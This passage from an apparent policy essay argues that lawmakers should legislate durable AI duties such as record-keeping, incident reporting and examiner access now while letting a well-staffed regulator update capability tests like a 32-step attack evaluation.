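These events support their warning but make a long wait harder to accept. They write that building a competent regulator takes years because it has to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing. The danger that prompted the government to act developed much faster. No model released up to February 2026 had completed the 32-step attack, but two completed it in April. A government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will probably have to improvise.

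Waiting also makes some information harder to get. ARI points out that human oversight of AI research shrinks as AI does more of the research, so the best time to require records is before that change is complete. A regulator that starts later won't know what normal progress looked like, so it will find it harder to recognize an acceleration.

But rapid progress is also a reason to keep detailed methods out of a statute. A rule that named a particular filter or set of test questions could be obsolete by the next release. The 32-step test may last longer as a trigger for basic safeguards, since models would still need those safeguards even if every model passed. But the test would then no longer distinguish the most dangerous models from the rest, so regulators would need a harder one to trigger stricter duties.

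Lawmakers could write the more durable duties into law now, such as keeping records, reporting incidents and giving examiners access, and let a regulator change the tests. They would have to give the regulator enough staff and a short deadline. The Basel Committee's final standards will have taken almost ten years to come into force in nearly all of its member jurisdictions. At the pace of Anthropic's two releases, a developer would release about 27 models in that time.
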